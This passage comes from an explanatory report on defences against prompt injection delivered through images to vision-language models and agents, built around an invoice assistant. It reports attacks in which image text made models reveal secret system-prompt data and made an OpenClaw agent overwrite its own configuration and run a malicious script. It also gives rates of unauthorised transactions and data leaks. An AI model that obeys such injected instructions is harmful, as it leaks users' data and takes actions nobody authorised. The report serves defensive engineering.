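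As in the image-processing tests, the researchers tuned the attacks only against unprotected models, so an attacker who adapted them to the defences might do better.

A filter can also change the picture itself. *Devil in the Lens* (2026), a study of smart glasses and other wearable devices, proposes a defence called TaCo-Guard. It uses OCR to find areas of text and a language model to score how suspicious each one is, then masks the most suspicious areas before the main model receives the picture. This often cut the attack success rate by more than 80%, in some cases to nearly zero. Masking too much can remove information the user needs.

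*Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* compares two simpler kinds of masking. Strict masking covers all text, while loose masking covers only words from a fixed list. The study found a trade-off between security and usefulness. Neither kind suits the invoice assistant well, because strict masking would leave it no text to read and an attacker can get round a word list by choosing other words.

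OCR defences are also weak because a VLM can sometimes read print that the OCR program misses. And some fraud involves no instruction to the model. An invoice with a false bank account number contains only normal invoice text, so the company can detect the fraud only by checking the number against its own records.

### Telling the model that image text is data

A system prompt takes almost no effort to add, and both tested prompts prevented most of the attacks on Claude and Gemini. On GPT-5.5, the prompt about tool calls made no measurable difference, even though it described the general form of the attack's wording. Operators therefore can't assume that a prompt that protects one model will protect another.

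In another test, the system prompt contained invented personal details, such as health conditions, and told the model not to reveal them. The user asked an ordinary question about a document. An adapted line of text in the picture still made Claude Opus 4.7 reveal the chosen detail in 90% of trials, and made GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reveal it in 99%.

Chen and colleagues also attacked OpenClaw, an AI agent that people can connect to chat services such as Discord. Its system prompt forbids following instructions in outside content, and further notices surround messages from strangers. In a simulation, the researchers tried to make the agent overwrite one of its own configuration files:

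| Attack | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Text message only | 0% | 32% |
| Text message and picture | 90% | 100% |

In the text-only attacks, the attacker had up to 1,600 attempts to find wording that worked. The picture thus let the attacker get past prompts that had stopped text attacks fairly well. The researchers then repeated the attack on a real OpenClaw agent, which downloaded and ran a malicious script.

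An easy change that might help is to deliver the picture as the result of a tool call, which some services allow. In these tests, the picture arrived as part of the user's message, which models are trained to give considerable authority. The researchers expect attacks to work less well through tool results, because models are trained to give those a lower priority, but they did not test this.

### Training models to resist

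Developers can also train the model to refuse instructions from outside content. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's safety report on that model, describes training it against an automated attacker called GPT-Red so that it learns to resist attacks while still completing the user's task. In OpenAI's own tests of instructions in outside content, the share of attacks that failed rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so successful attacks fell from about one in 27 to about one in 480.

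Attackers did better in a test with 1,810 selected attacks from Gray Swan, which tests the security of AI systems. With 15 attempts at each scenario, they succeeded in an estimated 8.5% of cases against GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% against its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic reports similar progress with Claude Opus 5, which its *System Card* (2026) describes as an upgrade to Opus 4.8. According to The Decoder, the attack success rate after 15 attempts in a Gray Swan test fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. No attack succeeded in 129 tests of browser agents, though the true rate could still be about 2%. The two companies may have used different attacks and settings, so these figures don't show that Claude is safer than GPT. A more recent system card, for Claude Mythos 5.2, has its own section on prompt injection and is reviewed in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

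The Gray Swan result for GPT-6 Astra combines coding, tool use and computer use, so it doesn't show how well the model resists instructions in pictures. Earlier reports that separated text from screens found large differences. In Anthropic's February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6, reported by VentureBeat, all 200 attempts at an attack failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model worked through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6% without additional safeguards and 57.1% with them.

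If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, about 95% of attacks would have succeeded within 15 attempts. The actual rate was lower even after 200 attempts, so some scenarios must have been much harder to attack than others.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) also reported separate results for an agent that could browse the web either as text or by looking at pages. The table compares it with Operator o3, an earlier browsing agent from OpenAI, and gives the share of attacks that each resisted:

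| Test | ChatGPT agent | Operator o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant instructions, text browser | 99.5% | no figure |
| Irrelevant instructions, visual browser | 95% | 89% |
| Theft of data already in the conversation, visual browser | 78% | 80% |
| Theft of data the agent must first fetch, visual browser | 67% | 75% |

The comparison between text and pictures isn't quite fair, because OpenAI generated the text examples artificially, while the visual ones came from scenarios that human testers had found when trying to break the system. The newer agent was better at ignoring irrelevant instructions but slightly worse at preventing theft, so a newer product isn't necessarily more robust in every respect.

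In Chen and colleagues' tests, however, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most vulnerable of the three commercial models. Training is also limited to attacks that people or automated attackers have come up with. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 resisted most earlier attacks in those tests but failed far more often against wording that adapted to their replies.

In June 2026, Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, described a public challenge to extract a secret from an email assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6. After 6,000 attempts, nobody had succeeded. Willison concluded that the way developers train their models makes attacks much harder, but advised against systems in which an injection could cause irreversible damage.

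### Instructions without words

A picture can convey an instruction without any text. NVIDIA's *Securing Agentic AI* describes a row of images showing a printer, a person waving and a globe. A model interpreted the row as a rebus (a picture puzzle) for "print hello world" and wrote the program. In other demonstrations, models turned rows of icons into commands to read or delete a file.

OCR finds no words in a picture that gives instructions in icons, so a filter that checks only extracted text has nothing to examine. Reconstruction doesn't help either, because icons are large, simple shapes that survive compression and resizing at least as well as letters. NVIDIA suggests that these attacks work because developers now train models to reason about images and solve visual puzzles.

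The demonstrations show that models can interpret such symbols, but NVIDIA gives no success rates and doesn't describe a user task that the symbols had to override. A model that solves a picture puzzle when it has no other task may still ignore one when it has to enter an invoice amount. Many commercial models tend not to follow written instructions in pictures, and they may be no more likely to follow icons. A long bank account number would also be hard to express as a rebus. For now, written text is probably the greater danger to the invoice assistant.

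A VLM, rather than an OCR program, could check the picture for suspicious symbols, but it would also have to look at the attacker's picture, and the attacker could try to mislead it. NVIDIA recommends moving the main defence from the input to the output. Software should check what the model is about to do, whatever kind of input led to it, and ask for explicit confirmation before sensitive actions.

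### Restricting what the assistant can do

An instruction can't make the assistant send an email if the assistant has no way to send one. Software outside the model enforces this limit, so it holds even when the model follows the attacker's instruction completely.

Willison warns developers about systems that combine a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. An attacker who controls the untrusted content can use such a system to steal the private data. A diagram that Willison recommends widens the third element to include any ability to change things. It labels systems with all three elements "Danger" and systems with only two "Lower risk".

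A lower-risk assistant can still cause substantial losses. An invoice assistant with no access to private data could record a false amount if it reads strangers' documents and writes to the accounts. CrowdStrike's *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025), advice from a security vendor, recommends separating permission to read from permission to write. For instance, the invoice assistant might create a draft entry, while only the accounting system can release a payment.

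The OpenClaw attack shows why an agent shouldn't be able to edit its own instructions. The attack used one picture to overwrite a file that the agent loads every time it starts. The attacker's version approved certain actions in advance, and a later request then got past the agent's security prompts.

These restrictions take away useful functions. An assistant without email can't ask the supplier about an unclear date, and one that can't search old messages can't check whether the company ordered the goods.

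### Separating the picture from the decision

A stricter design keeps the model that reads the picture away from the part of the system that decides what to do. For the invoice, it could work like this:

1. One model reads the picture. It has no tools and no access to other data.
2. It fills in a form with fixed fields for the supplier number, invoice number, date, amount and bank account.
3. Ordinary software checks the form. The amount must be a number, the date must exist, and the account must match the one on file for that supplier.
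4. The accounting software creates a draft entry from the checked values. No model with access to tools ever receives the picture or the words in it.

An instruction in the picture may still influence the first model, but that model can only put values in the form. A command to forward emails would fail the check because it is neither a date nor a number. This applies the principle behind CDR to the picture's meaning. Like a parameterised query, it keeps the attacker's words from becoming a command.

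An attacker can still supply a false value in the correct format. If the picture causes the model to report 8,160 euros instead of 1,860, the form still looks valid. The software would need to compare the amount with the purchase order to find the error. The same comparison would catch accidental misreadings, such as those that blurred or flattened pages sometimes cause. European bank account numbers also include two check digits, which reveal most copying errors.

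The design suits invoices because the company knows in advance which facts it needs. It works less well for an assistant that summarises any document a user sends, since a summary is free text and can carry an instruction to the next model. Someone also has to define the fields and handle invoices that don't fit them.

### Asking the user first

Confirmation lets a person stop a harmful action before it happens. OpenAI found that ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation in every test involving a financial transaction, and in 91% of all the cases where it should have. OpenAI considers the 91% figure an underestimate. The agent also paused if the user stopped watching while it was using a sensitive website, such as a bank's.

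OpenAI later measured the effect of a confirmation policy, a set of instructions that tells the model when it must ask. The tests used realistic workplace tasks with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. They did not specifically test prompt injection, but the harmful outcomes were ones that an injection might also aim for:

| Harmful outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, without → with policy | GPT-6 Astra, without → with policy |
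|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% → 8.0% | 3.4% → 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% → 7.4% | 6.8% → 4.3% |
| Leak of data | 14.1% → 8.8% | 4.3% → 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message | 12.9% → 8.4% | 1.7% → 1.4% |

The policy prevented most of the older model's unauthorised transactions but made little difference to GPT-6 Astra, which had fewer harmful outcomes to begin with. It didn't eliminate them for either model, perhaps partly because the model itself had to recognise when to ask, and an instruction in a picture could interfere with that decision. A rule in the payment software would apply whatever the model concluded.

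A confirmation window should also show the person the recipient and amount from the actual command, because a model that has followed an attacker's instruction may describe the payment misleadingly.

People who approve hundreds of requests a day may stop reading them, and the checks take time. At 30 seconds each, checking 200 invoices a day would take 100 minutes. The company could require approval only for new bank accounts, unusually large amounts and invoices that don't match an order. Routine invoices would then be paid without approval, so an attacker whose invoice looked routine might succeed, but only for a small sum paid into an account that the supplier already uses.

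### Where reconstruction fits

CDR should run first, before OCR or any model opens the supplier's file. An OCR program also has to decode the picture, so it needs the same protection from malformed files as the assistant's software.

The sanitiser should also produce one final version of the picture that the OCR program, the model and any human reviewer all open. It can flatten transparent areas onto white and, if the model would otherwise shrink the picture, reduce it to the size the model accepts. If OCR reads the original upload while the model receives a smaller copy, the filter may approve a picture whose instruction appears only in the copy. A check that compares several sizes, such as ScaleGuard, can make its own reduced copies from the final version.

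If the assistant later enters a wrong amount, an investigator can open the stored copy of that file and see the pixels that the OCR program checked and the model read.
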